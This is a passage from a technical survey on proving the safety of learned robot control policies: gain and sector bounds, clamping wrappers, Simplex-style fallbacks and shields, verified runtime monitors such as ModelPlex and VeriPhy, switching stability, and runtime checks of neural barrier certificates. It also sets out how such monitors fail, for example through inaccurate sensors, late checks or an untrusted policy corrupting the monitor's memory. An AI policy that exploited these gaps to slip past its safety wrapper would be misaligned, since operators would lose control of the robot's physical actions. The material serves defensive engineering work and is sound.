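A wrapper can enforce |w| ≤ k|x| by measuring the tilt and clipping w to the range from −k|x| to k|x|. With V = x², the rate of change −4x² + 2xw is then at most −(4 − 2k)x², so the tilt shrinks at least as fast as e⁻⁽²⁻ᵏ⁾ᵗ. For k = 1, the tilt halves within 0.69 seconds, twice the time the base controller needs alone. For k = 1.9, halving can take 6.9 seconds.

Working close to the limit also amplifies errors. Suppose the tilt sensor can be wrong by 0.02, and both the base controller and the clamp use its reading. Without the policy, the robot can come to rest at a tilt of up to 0.03. With the worst policy the clamp allows, the maximum rises to 0.04 for k = 1 and 0.22 for k = 1.9.

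A more basic drawback of a proportional clamp is that it forces w to zero when the robot is upright, so the policy can never start a movement from there. Most designers would choose a fixed clamp such as |w| ≤ 1, which lets the policy act at any tilt. The proof then guarantees only that the robot ends up within 0.5 of upright from any starting tilt, not that it returns to zero.

With the policy 3x clamped in this way, the loop follows x' = x for small tilts. A tilt of 0.01 grows to 1/3 in 3.5 seconds. The clamp then takes effect, and the robot settles at 0.5, or at −0.5 if the initial tilt was negative. The upright position is an unstable equilibrium of this loop, even though the robot never falls.

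In the maximum norm, the fixed clamp ensures ‖w‖ ≤ 1 whatever the policy does, so the policy block has gain 0 and bias 1. The product of the gains is therefore 0, and the small-gain theorem applies.

In the energy norm, a fixed clamp does not guarantee that a policy has finite gain, even with a bias term. A policy that keeps w at 1 while the tilt stays at 0 has ‖x‖_T = 0 but ‖w‖_T = √T, which eventually exceeds any fixed bias. The theorem's conclusion that the tilt has finite energy would also be false, because a robot that leans at 0.5 forever has a tilt of infinite energy. Jasim and Veres's theorem therefore cannot cover a fixed clamp around an arbitrary policy, while Doll and Shames's can. The clamped 3x policy does have finite gain in the energy norm, since |w| never exceeds 3|x|, but that gain is 3 and the product of the gains is again 3/2.

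Teel and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which the gain may depend on the size of the signal, which fits this case well. For a tilt of size s, the clamped policy pushes with at most 3s or 1, whichever is smaller, and the plant block halves that. This bound is larger than s when s is below 0.5, so small tilts can grow, but it is smaller than s when s is above 0.5, so large tilts must shrink.

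The two kinds of clamp can also be combined. If |w| ≤ k|x| + c, the tilt ends within c/(2 − k) of upright. With k = 1 and c = 0.2, the robot ends within 0.2 of upright.

With several motors, the engineer has to check which norm the theorem uses. If the wrapper clips each of seven joint commands to the range from −1 to 1, the command vector can still have a Euclidean norm of √7, about 2.65. In Lean, the default norm of a pair is the larger of the two components' norms, and Doll and Shames had to select a different one explicitly.

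### A set-point policy that makes a stable inner loop diverge

In the set-point wiring, engineers often prove that the inner loop is stable and let the policy set any target. This is sound if the target is fixed or comes from outside the loop. But if the policy computes the target from measurements of the robot, it creates a second feedback loop around the first, which the inner-loop proof does not cover.

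Take the plain set-point controller u = −3(x − r), without the extra term that earlier held the robot exactly at its target. The loop becomes

x' = −2x + 3r.

For any fixed r, the tilt settles at 1.5r, and the pole is still at −2. But if the policy always returns the current tilt as the target, r = x, the error is zero, the motors do nothing, and the robot falls.

The small-gain theorem gives the right condition. The block from r to x has gain 3/2, so the policy's gain must stay below 2/3. The policy r = x has gain 1 and does not meet this condition. With the extra term, the loop is x' = −2x + 2r and the limit rises to 1. The gain of r = x then equals the limit, and the robot stays at whatever tilt it has.

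A policy can naturally return r = x, which means "stay where you are". Many policies output a movement relative to the current position, and a zero movement produces this target. Clamping the size of the movement doesn't help, and it restricts the base controller along with the policy. Since u = 3(r − x), limiting |r − x| to 0.1 limits the motors' push to 0.3, and the robot can't recover from any tilt beyond 0.3. An arm that holds its position when the command is zero tolerates relative targets much better than a balancing robot does.

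Clamping the target itself to |r| ≤ 0.2 ensures that the tilt ends within 0.3 of upright. The policy that copies the tilt drives the robot to that limit.

### Sector bounds and quadratic constraints

A gain bound does not distinguish w = −1.9x from w = 1.9x, although the first helps the base controller and the second nearly cancels it. A sector bound accounts for the sign of w relative to x. An instantaneous policy lies in the sector from α to β if w is always between αx and βx. The gain bound |w| ≤ k|x| is the sector from −k to k.

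A policy in the sector from −6 to 1 can have a gain of 6, which makes the product of gains 3, so the small-gain theorem does not apply. It does apply if we write w = −2.5x + v, where −2.5 is the middle of the sector, and move the known part, −2.5x, into the plant. The loop becomes x' = −4.5x + v with |v| ≤ 3.5|x|. The new plant block has gain 1/4.5, so the product is 0.78. The same calculation shows that the small loop is stable for any sector whose upper end is below 2, however low the lower end is. The argument as given requires the policy to act without delay, as the case of w = −3x with old images shows.

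The circle theorem extends this idea to any linear plant with one input and one output. It replaces the point −1 in Nyquist's test with a disc whose position and size depend on the sector. It can also apply to an unstable plant, which has no finite gain, if the policy's corrective action always stays within suitable limits.

Teel and colleagues illustrate this with the plant 175/((s − 1)(s + 4)²). They fit a disc with centre −8.1 and radius 2.2 inside the curve. The disc runs from −10.3 to −5.9, and the reciprocals of these numbers give the sector. Any controller that pushes back with between 0.097 and 0.169 times the output is therefore safe. The handbook instead prints 0.214 to 0.372, which is about 2.2 times too large, apparently because both limits were multiplied by the radius. The disc for the printed sector cuts the curve, so the theorem does not cover that sector. Constant factors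 in the printed range do stabilise this plant, so a few simulations would not have exposed the mistake, but a formal proof would have failed at the step that derives the sector.

Integral quadratic constraints, or IQCs, generalise sectors further. Zenati and Aouf (2026), in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach*, explain the principle: remove the difficult block from the analysis and keep only an inequality between its input and output. For a sector the inequality is

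(w − αx)(βx − w) ≥ 0.

An IQC requires only that the integral of such an expression is not negative, so it can also describe delays, components with memory and errors in the plant model. An engineer can combine several IQCs, each with its own weight, and a solver searches for the weights and a Lyapunov function that together prove stability.

For the small loop with |w| ≤ |x|, the constraint is x² − w² ≥ 0. With V = x² and a weight of 2,

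V' = −x² − w² − (x − w)² − 2(x² − w²).

The last term is never positive, so V' ≤ −x² and the robot returns to upright. A proof assistant only has to multiply out the brackets to check the identity, as with the solver's identity for V' in the previous section. If the constraint holds only in integrated form, integrating the identity still shows that the tilt's total energy is at most x(0)². This step needs the integrated constraint to hold up to every time T, which Zenati and Aouf call a hard constraint. Soft constraints hold only when integrated over all time and need a more delicate argument.

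Passivity is a related condition that depends only on sign. In the small loop, it requires that the integral of xw never become positive, so that on balance the policy pushes against the tilt. The loop is then stable no matter how strongly the policy pushes.

The small-gain theorem seems to be the only one of these methods with a published machine-checked proof. Doll and Shames's library defines passive systems, and its documentation, *Nonlinear dynamical systems & control theory*, has a chapter on them, but proving the passivity theorems is the project's next goal. In November 2026, Mejari and colleagues listed the control results that proof assistants have covered. The list includes Lyapunov, LaSalle and small-gain theory but no circle or IQC theorem. They also mention two recent Lean repositories, one by Gokhale and Bullo and one by Forgione, which may contain more results.

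The identity above and Lyapunov's theorem are enough to prove stability for a particular loop with a sector bound, and both are feasible to formalize in Lean or Rocq today. The missing general theorems would mainly help with delays and frequency-dependent constraints.

### Training a network under a stability margin

Engineers can train a policy to satisfy a quadratic constraint from the start, instead of clamping it after training. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, do this with a margin that allows the loop's gain and lag to change at the same time. They write the network as a linear system connected to tanh neurons. Because tanh lies in the sector from 0 to 1, one quadratic constraint describes all the neurons. After each reinforcement-learning step to improve the reward, a solver tries to certify the margin. If it cannot, the training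 procedure replaces the network with a nearby one that has a certificate.

In a simulation of a flexible rod mounted on a cart, with a maximum possible reward of 4,000, two networks trained without any constraint reached about 3,000. The network with the guaranteed margin reached about 2,250, and a linear controller with the same margin reached about 1,500. The guarantee therefore reduced the network's reward by about a quarter, but the network still did much better than the linear controller. The experiment used only one simulated plant and three training runs per controller, so the exact ratio means little.

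The certificate is a numerical matrix inequality, and no proof assistant checked it. For this controller, with 16 neurons, the matrix has only 21 rows, so an exact check looks feasible. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters is far too large for the method. The margin also applies to a simplified plant with a rigid rod, and is supposed to cover the difference between that plant and the one with a flexible rod.

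In *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) limit the network's slope instead. They compute how fast the controller's output can change with its input while the loop stays stable near its equilibrium, across a range of plant parameters such as a drone's payload. They then train a network within that limit.

A slope limit avoids the main drawback of the proportional clamp because it allows a nonzero output when the robot is upright. In the small loop, any policy w = g(x) with slope below 2 has a single resting tilt, which the robot approaches from every starting point. For example, w = 0.5 + 0.5x brings the robot to rest at a tilt of 1/3. But a wrapper cannot enforce a slope limit by cutting off large outputs, so the limit has to come from training or from an analysis of the network's weights.

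Zenati and Aouf bound how far the robot with the neural controller can stray from a trusted reference loop, which is a more practical property than stability. Their method works on an already trained network, and they apply it to a single-joint robot arm and a lander. For the small loop, the reference could be the base controller alone. The difference between the two motions starts at zero and follows the same equation as the tilt, so with |w| ≤ 1 the policy can never move the robot more than 0.5 away from where the base controller would have taken it.

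### How much skill a bound costs

A bound tight enough for a proof may leave the policy too weak to be useful. Roboticists have some evidence on this, because they often train bounded corrections for reasons unrelated to proofs. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that Johannink and colleagues learned corrections to a conventional feedback controller for real assembly tasks, and that a later method, Policy Decorator, learned corrections of limited size for large policies trained by imitation.

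*Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026) compares three bounds on a learned policy. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model steers a microrobot as it pushes a cell through moving liquid, and the policy corrects the robot's velocity. The researchers limited the correction to 5, 15 or 30 percent of the maximum speed and ran 20 trials of each. At 5 percent, the policy could not make up for the drift and often failed. It did best at 15 percent and was less reliable at 30 percent, probably because it sometimes overcorrected. A suitable bound can therefore improve performance, but the researchers found the 15 percent by trial, and the best bound for the task may not satisfy a stability theorem.

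In *ViTaR* (2026), a learned module corrects a frozen vision-language-action model and chooses the size of each correction. Fixing the size lowered average success from 61.3 to 45.0 percent. Both versions had the same safety limits, so the drop came from fixing the size rather than from limiting it. This suggests that a wrapper should set a maximum size and let the policy choose any size below it.

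Part of the loss may arise in training. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines methods that multiply the learned correction by a small factor and add it to the base action. The network that estimates future reward receives only the sum as input. The base action can then dominate the sum, making it hard for the network to distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

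A different architecture removes the limit of 2. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) proves that, from suitable starting states, a learned block with any finite gain keeps the loop stable and within its constraints. It also proves the converse, that a suitable learned block can produce every stable behaviour in the class considered, so in principle the architecture doesn't restrict the policy beyond requiring stability.

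The design, known as internal model control, changes the policy's input. In the small loop, the wrapper would simulate a copy of the robot, x̂' = −2x̂ + w, and give the policy only the difference e = x − x̂. The policy's commands affect the robot and the copy equally, so they cancel in e, and without disturbances e' = −2e whatever the policy does. The policy's input no longer depends on its own actions, so there is no second loop that could become unstable.

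Suppose the copy starts upright and the policy outputs w = Ke. The tilt is then x(0)(1 + Kt)e⁻²ᵗ, which decays to zero for every K. With K = 3, where the direct policy w = 3x made the robot fall, the tilt peaks at 7.5 percent above its starting value. With K = 100 the loop is still stable, but the tilt first grows to almost 19 times its starting value, which is reason enough to keep a clamp on w.

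The cancellation also depends on an accurate copy. Suppose the real plant is x' = 1.1x + u, while the copy assumes x' = x + u. The difference then follows e' = −2e + 0.1x, so the policy's output slightly affects its own input. The loop is now stable only for K below 38, so the error is harmless at K = 3 but makes the robot fall at K = 100.

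## Wrappers that can override the policy

A clamp reduces large commands even when they are harmless. A wrapper can instead pass the policy's commands through unchanged and take over only when the robot comes close to danger. In the Simplex arrangement, the wrapper contains a trusted fallback controller and a rule for switching between it and the policy. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes this arrangement as widely adopted in control. A shield checks each command and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. A safety filter also checks each command, but it searches for the safe command closest to the policy's proposal.

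### Handing over in time

In this example, the balancing robot's motors are again limited to pushes between −1 and 1, and the policy sets the whole command u. The robot must never tilt beyond 0.8. The fallback is the base controller, u = −3x, clipped to the motors' limits. It brings the robot back towards upright from any tilt up to 0.8.

The wrapper reads the tilt every 0.1 seconds. In the worst case, the policy pushes outwards at full strength until the next reading, and a tilt of x grows to 1.105(x + 1) − 1. A tilt of 0.62 would grow to 0.79. The wrapper can therefore leave the policy in control while |x| ≤ 0.62 and use the fallback otherwise.

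The general theorem has the same shape:

Suppose the robot starts in a set of safe states, the fallback always keeps it in that set, and the switching rule hands control to the fallback before the policy can take the robot out. Then the robot stays in the set forever, whatever the policy does.

The proof is an induction over the readings. If the robot is in the set at one reading, either the fallback acts and keeps it there, or the policy acts and the rule ensures that it is still there at the next reading. The proof does not depend on how the policy works, so the policy can be a network with billions of parameters or even a malicious program.

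A shield can be less restrictive with the same set because it checks the proposed command as well as the tilt. At a tilt of 0.7, the switching rule above would exclude the policy altogether. A shield would allow the command u = 0, which would take the robot only to 0.77 by the next reading. It would block u = 1, which would take the robot to 0.88, whereas a safety filter would reduce that command to 0.25.

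The theorem makes three assumptions about the robot, and the small loop fails quickly without them:

- *Measurements are accurate and on time.* If the sensor reads 0.62 when the tilt is really 0.67, the policy can push the robot to 0.85, past the limit. If each reading is 0.1 seconds old, the robot can reach 0.98, and beyond 1 the motors are too weak to save it.
- *The fallback works.* Switching off the motors, for example, would let this robot fall.
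- *The model is right.* With a load that changes the plant to x' = 1.5x + u, the motors can recover only from tilts below 2/3. The policy can now take the robot from 0.62 to 0.83 between two readings, and it falls although the fallback took over exactly when the rule required.

### From a proof to a monitor

An engineer can prove such a theorem in KeYmaera X as a formula of the form init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe. This means that the robot stays safe from any allowed starting state, however many times the controller and the plant run in turn. The controller in the formula can list all the commands that are safe in each state instead of computing a single one, and the proof then covers every way of choosing among them.

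*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) is a method that turns such a proof into run-time monitors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) explains the method with a robot that drives down a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. The robot's top speed is V, and its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The model's controller may choose any speed from 0 to V if d ≥ εV, and may always stop. Since the robot cannot cover more than εV before the controller runs again, it never hits a stationary obstacle.

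From this model, ModelPlex derives a controller monitor, a formula that relates the measured distance to the speed v that the untrusted controller proposes:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v ≤ V) or v = 0.

The full formula also checks the timer and the constants. KeYmaera X proves that whenever the formula holds, the verified model permits the proposed speed. The formula contains no differential equations or quantifiers, so a small computer can evaluate it in every control cycle. If the formula is false, the wrapper stops the robot.

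A second formula, the plant monitor, checks sensor readings against the model. When the next reading arrives after t seconds, with t at most ε, the new distance must be at least v(ε − t). This is looser than the exact prediction d − vt, because real sensor readings would constantly violate an exact equation. It also allows deviations that do not yet threaten safety. At 25 centimetres per second with ε = 0.22, a reading after 0.2 seconds raises the alarm only if less than half a centimetre remains. An obstacle that jumps from 50 centimetres away to 10 therefore raises no alarm, which is fine if the robot can still stop. A jump to 0.3 centimetres does raise the alarm, but perhaps too late. Bohrer and colleagues accept this, and state that no fallback can guarantee safety once the physical assumptions have failed.

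Even when overrides work, a policy that the wrapper keeps interrupting does its job badly. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes using the monitor during training too. A numerical version of the monitor's formula measures how far a command is from being unsafe, and adding this margin to the reward steers the policy towards commands the wrapper will accept.

### VeriPhy on a ground robot

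A monitor proved correct for real numbers still has to run on a processor with finite precision. VeriPhy carries the corridor proof down to machine code in four steps:

1. KeYmaera X checks the proof that the model is safe.
2. ModelPlex generates a "sandbox", a loop that contains the untrusted controller, both monitors and the fallback, and KeYmaera X proves that this loop is safe as well.
3. A theorem in Isabelle justifies replacing real numbers with intervals whose ends are 32-bit integers. When the intervals are too wide to settle a comparison, the result is "unknown", and the sandbox uses the fallback.
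4. The CakeML compiler, verified in the proof assistant HOL4, turns the sandbox into a program for ARM or x64 processors.

The result is a theorem that the robot is in a safe state as long as the compiled program reports no violation of the plant model and does not run out of memory. To avoid relying on KeYmaera X alone for the first two steps, VeriPhy exports the proof to a separate checker that was proved correct in Isabelle. The exported proofs have about 200,000 inference steps for the larger examples. Rechecking the corridor example took 6.5 seconds. The checker accepts facts of real arithmetic without proof because verified procedures for them were too slow.

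The theorem also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot write to the sandbox's memory. If a learned policy and the monitor run in the same process, a memory error in the policy's software could corrupt the monitor.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the program on a GoPiGo3, a small commercial robot with two driven wheels and a laser distance sensor. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres per second. One controller behaved correctly and never triggered the monitor. A deliberately faulty one jumped to full speed near the obstacle, and the sandbox overrode it about 4.6 centimetres away. The robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from the obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it, so the wrapper was not too restrictive to be useful.

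The theorem for the CakeML program treats each sensor reading as exact. The real sensor can be off by 3 centimetres and detects an obstacle only about 94 percent of the time. The robot's stopping margin of about 3 centimetres allows for the measurement error. A missed obstacle is worse, because the controller monitor then receives a large value of d and allows the robot to drive, which would be safe if that value were accurate. The intervals in step 3 could represent an uncertain distance, but the tests did not use them that way.

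A follow-up, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), verifies a robot that steers through a series of waypoints in the plane with speed limits. It proves that the robot stays safe and that it makes the progress it should (liveness). These guarantees hold only if the waypoints are chosen safely. In the set-point wiring, the learned policy chooses them, so the wrapper would also need to check the waypoints. In the experiments, the physical assumptions held, but closer compliance with the model reduced performance somewhat.

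### Shields that learn about the plant

A shield built for the worst-case plant is often too strict. The loaded balancing robot x' = cx + u, with |u| ≤ 1, can recover only from tilts below 1/c. If the engineer knows only that c is at most 1.5, the shield must keep the tilt below 0.67. If measurements later show that c is at most 1.1, the shield can allow tilts up to 0.9.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of relaxation rigorous. Before the robot starts, the engineer writes a model with unknown quantities and proves it safe once, for all values of the bounds on those quantities. At run time, the shield inserts the best bounds it has.

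Their first example is a train that must stop before a given point. When the train is commanded to accelerate at u, it actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield relies only on the braking rate that the current bounds guarantee, which is the lower bound on θ times B, minus the upper bound on φ, where B is the strongest braking that can be commanded. For a train travelling at 20 metres per second with B = 1 metre per second squared, a lower bound of 0.8 on θ and an upper bound of 0.2 on φ guarantee a braking rate of 0.6 metres per second squared and a stopping distance of at most 333 metres. Tightening the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05 shortens that distance to 222 metres, so the policy can keep the train at speed for longer.

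Two acceleration measurements at different commands are enough to estimate θ, because the difference in acceleration divided by the difference in command equals θ plus noise. The engineer writes such estimation rules in a special language, which generates a proof obligation for each rule. Another condition on the model ensures that new knowledge never makes a safe state unsafe. Without this condition, a better estimate could leave a moving train in a state that no proof covers.

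The unknown can also be a function. In a second example, the track's unknown slope adds f(x) to the train's acceleration at position x. The engineer knows a global upper bound F on f and a limit k on how much f can change per metre. A measurement at one place therefore also bounds f nearby, though the bound loosens as the train moves away. With B = 1, F = 0.5 and a speed of 20 metres per second, the global bound alone gives a stopping distance of 400 metres. If the train has just measured f ≤ 0.05 and k is 0.0005 per metre, f cannot exceed 0.25 over the next 400 metres, so the train can stop in 267 metres.

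Because measurements are noisy, any estimated bound may be wrong, so the guarantee is probabilistic. An agent can learn when to use its permitted risk on a new estimate. In the first example, the guarantee also depends on θ and φ staying constant. If rain weakens the brakes halfway through the journey, the bound from the old measurements is too optimistic and the proof does not apply.

A classical shield guarantees that the robot never reaches a bad state and that the shield never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can offer both guarantees if the specification tolerates some risk. Their argument applies to a robot that enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has one action that is certain to wreck the robot, and the specification allows a wreck with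 probability at most one half. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, meets the specification. But a shield that allows both fatal actions also allows a policy that takes both, which always wrecks the robot. The shield therefore has to block at least one of them, which interferes with a policy that meets the specification.

Heck and colleagues also show that a popular kind of probabilistic shield does not guarantee any level of safety. It blocks an action only if that action alone raises the risk too much, so several moderately risky actions in a row can exceed the limit. Their own shields guarantee safety and become more permissive as they collect records of the policy's behaviour. These results concern models with finitely many states, so an engineer would have to reduce a robot arm to such a model before applying them.

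### Safe switching that never settles

The handover theorem guarantees that the robot stays in a set, but not that it comes to rest. Suppose the policy in the small loop always pushes outwards with u = 1. The wrapper lets the policy act at a tilt of 0.62, and the robot moves to 0.79. The fallback then takes about 0.6 seconds to bring the robot back to 0.62, where the policy takes over again. The robot rocks back and forth forever within its safe range, although the fallback alone would return it to upright.

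Switching can do worse than prevent convergence. Consider two systems with two state variables, which might be the same robot under two different controllers:

- First system: x' = −0.1x + y, y' = −10x − 0.1y.
- Second system: x' = −0.1x + 10y, y' = −x − 0.1y.

Both systems have poles at −0.1 ± 3.16i, so each is asymptotically stable. In the plane of x and y, both move clockwise around the origin on slowly shrinking ellipses. The first system's ellipses are about three times as tall as they are wide, and the second's are about three times as wide as they are tall.

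If the first system runs in the second and fourth quadrants and the second system runs in the other two, the state grows. From x = 0, y = 1, the second system moves the state along its wide ellipse through the first quadrant to x = 3.01, y = 0. The first system then moves it along its tall ellipse through the fourth quadrant to x = 0, y = −9.05. This half turn takes one second and increases the state ninefold. After five seconds, the state is about 60,000 times its original size. If the quadrants are swapped, the state instead shrinks to one-eleventh of its size every half turn.

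A machine-checked stability proof for each controller would be correct but would not reveal the instability, which comes from the switching rule. A safety wrapper could limit the growth by switching to the first system at the edge of the region 10x² + y² ≤ 100, which that system never leaves. If the wrapper returns to the quadrant rule whenever the state is small again, the state stays bounded but keeps growing and shrinking forever.

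One remedy is a common Lyapunov function, a single V that decreases under every controller and therefore decreases however the wrapper switches between them. For the small loop, V = x² works with any set of stable linear controllers because the loop has only one state variable. The two systems above have no common Lyapunov function, since one would rule out the growth just calculated.

The other remedy is to switch slowly. The first system has the Lyapunov function V₁ = 10x² + y² and the second has V₂ = x² + 10y². Each decays like e⁻⁰·²ᵗ under its own system, and neither is ever more than ten times the other. At a switch, the newly active system's function is therefore at most 10 times the previous one, and it decays by that factor in ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 seconds. If the wrapper stays with each system for longer than this dwell time, the state converges to zero.

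KeYmaera X can check both arguments. *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (2021) models the switching rule as a looping program and proves stability for a pair of systems with a common Lyapunov function. For another pair, whose systems have different Lyapunov functions, it proves stability with a dwell time of 3, using the same comparison of decay and loss. Adding a third system required only small changes to the proof. In *Verifying Switched System Stability With Logic*, Tan and Mitsch (2021) fully automate such proofs for standard kinds of switching, including the search for Lyapunov functions.

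Neither remedy applies directly to a wrapper around a learned policy. Both require a decreasing Lyapunov function for every mode, and nobody has one for the mode in which the policy is in control. A dwell time is also unsafe if it makes the wrapper wait before overriding the policy, so it can safely delay only the return from the fallback to the policy.

One solution is to tighten the limit after each override. In the small loop, the wrapper could halve the tilt at which it takes over, from 0.62 to 0.31 the first time, and return control only below the new limit. If the overrides never stop, the tilt converges to zero. But after ten overrides the limit is 0.0006, and the policy can do almost nothing. An engineer who wants a useful policy will probably accept bounded motion while the policy is in control, and convergence only once the fallback takes over permanently.

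### Checking a whole motion in advance

*LEAP* checks a complete plan before the robot moves, using conditions that a language model writes in Lean. Each condition is an inequality, such as a requirement that the friction force stay above a minimum. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin by which the plan meets each condition, over all the scenes that the measurements allow. The plan passes if every lower bound is at least zero. The arithmetic is exact, and Lean's kernel can also check a theorem that the plan satisfies every condition.

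Fan and colleagues demonstrate the method with an arm that lifts a transparent cup. When the cup is empty, the conditions allow a grip on the rim, the handle or the side. Filling it with water doubles its estimated mass. A rim grip would then have to be 26 millimetres deep instead of 13, and a handle grip would need 43 millimetres on a bar only 23 millimetres long. Only the side grip remains. Without *LEAP*, the same language model put the gripper's jaws into the water. The demonstration was not fully verified, since an operator chose the grips for the empty cup and set a 6-centimetre lift for the full one after Lean had checked a lift of only 3 centimetres.

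In a test on a real table, the arm had to put a ball into a bowl and then put the bowl onto a plate. *LEAP* succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, acting directly, succeeded in 5 of 15. Each made five attempts with each of three balls. The results are good evidence that the success rates differ, but 15 attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely.

Fan and colleagues also had people steer the arm through 30 motions, half of which failed, and had both systems predict each outcome before the motion ran. *LEAP* was right every time and Astra only twice. Always predicting success would have been right 15 times, so Astra's score is low enough that its test may have been set up incorrectly. *LEAP*'s score shows that its check works on motions from other sources, which is how a wrapper would use it on a learned policy.

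The check can also reject correct motions. Fan and colleagues applied it to recordings of successful robot demonstrations. When they used three recordings from one task to calibrate the conditions, the check accepted only 66.7 percent of the others. With 100 recordings, it accepted 98 percent. They had video of 28 of the rejected demonstrations, and all 28 had succeeded. After a false rejection, such an arm loses only the time it takes to plan again.

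The certificate in *LEAP* covers only the points along the motion that the verifier checks. It also covers only the conditions that the language model and the library's laws supply, and the surrounding software adds none. If the model omits the requirement that the arm stay clear of a person's hand, a plan that hits the hand can pass every check. The corridor robot's safety condition, by contrast, came from an engineer. A fixed set of conditions that the model cannot remove would remove much of this risk.

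### Checking a neural certificate during operation

For complicated robots, engineers often train a second neural network to compute a barrier function B, which serves as the safety argument. B must be nonnegative wherever the robot may start, negative in unsafe states, and unable to fall below zero as the robot moves. In the small loop, B = 0.64 − x² is a barrier for the fallback because it is negative beyond a tilt of 0.8 and never decreases while the fallback acts. A trained barrier may violate these conditions in some states, and checking a large network over all states in advance can be too slow.

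Henzinger and colleagues check the barrier's conditions only where the robot is about to go. At each step, their monitor computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach within a chosen horizon, given known limits on its commands. If that region contains unsafe states, the monitor looks for the part of the barrier's boundary between the robot and those states and verifies the conditions there. This is fast because their networks consist of rectified linear units, which make the barrier piecewise linear. Because each check takes time, it covers the horizon plus two observation intervals and must finish within one interval. They prove that, under these assumptions, the monitor warns before the robot reaches a state where the barrier is invalid.

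The method was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control step of 0.1 seconds. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, verification in advance produced no answer within two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average and found violations during flight. It found them in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 164 with a 20-second horizon. Many runs therefore never came near the faulty parts of the barrier, so an incorrect certificate can still be good enough for a particular flight.

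The theorem requires every check to finish in time, and an average check time below 16 milliseconds does not guarantee that. Henzinger and colleagues add that checks take longer near the boundary, where the monitor has more pieces to verify, so the fail-safe may react too late. The method also needs a correct model of the plant to predict where the robot can go.

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use statistics instead of a model. Their robots are subject to random disturbances, and their barrier B uses the opposite sign convention. B is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not increase on average. If B has these properties and starts at 0.05, the robot leaves the safe region with probability at most 5 percent.

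Their monitor tests the last property by tracking a number M, which starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is set before that change is observed. If B does not increase on average, neither does M, however λ is chosen, and the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being triggered falsely during an episode, however long the episode lasts. The simplest choice, λ = 1/B, triggers the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. Cao and colleagues choose λ from recent changes in B, so that the monitor also detects a steady rise after an earlier fall.

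The monitor was tested with the vision-language-action model π0.5 on three tasks, such as opening a drawer. Each of six deliberately introduced faults either rotated the arm's commands or pushed its hand with a constant force. A run counted as unsafe if the hand left a box around the workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

| Outcome of 180 runs with faults | No intervention | Stop at the alarm |
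|---|---|---|
| Hand left the box | 83 | 19 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 runs and in none of the runs without faults. At least 54 of those alarms came in runs where the hand would have stayed in the box anyway. Stopping those runs did little harm here, because the faulty policy completed hardly any tasks. These results use a low threshold early in each run, which guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 27 percent. With a constant threshold and a guarantee of at most 10 percent, the hand left the box in 40 runs instead of 19.

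Most of the remaining failures happened fast. In some runs the hand left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had collected enough evidence. The statistical guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, whereas the theorem about handing over rules out missed dangers but needs a model. For an arm, an engineer could combine a simple rule that stops the hand before it reaches the edge of the box with a statistical monitor that detects problems further inside.

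## Proving properties of the network itself

A clamp forces the policy's output into a range that a stability proof can use. A proof that the network's output always stays in that range makes the clamp unnecessary, and it can sometimes show more, such as which tilt the robot settles at. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a very long formula. Several tools can prove properties of such formulas, but so far they have done so mostly for small networks that control plants with few state variables.

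### Bounding the output over a region

Let the policy in the small loop be a network with two rectified linear units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x + 1), h₂ = max(0, 2x), w = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose the robot starts at a tilt between −1/2 and 1/2. As before, if |w| ≤ 1 at every tilt in that range, the tilt never leaves it.

Interval propagation computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on:

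1. Since x lies in [−1/2, 1/2], 2x + 1 lies in [0, 2] and 2x lies in [−1, 1].
2. Replacing negative values with 0 puts h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1].
3. The output w is smallest for h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, and largest for h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so w lies in [−2, 2].

This result is correct but too weak to prove that the robot stays in its range. The true range of w is [0, 1], because w equals 1 + 2x for negative tilts and 1 − 2x for positive ones. Step 3 gives a wider range because it pairs h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, although h₁ reaches 2 only at x = 1/2, where h₂ is 1.

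Splitting the region into pieces tightens the bound. On a piece from 0 to *a*, the method gives w ≤ 1 + 2*a*, so a width of 0.005 is enough to prove w ≤ 1.01 there, but no finite number of pieces is enough to prove w ≤ 1.

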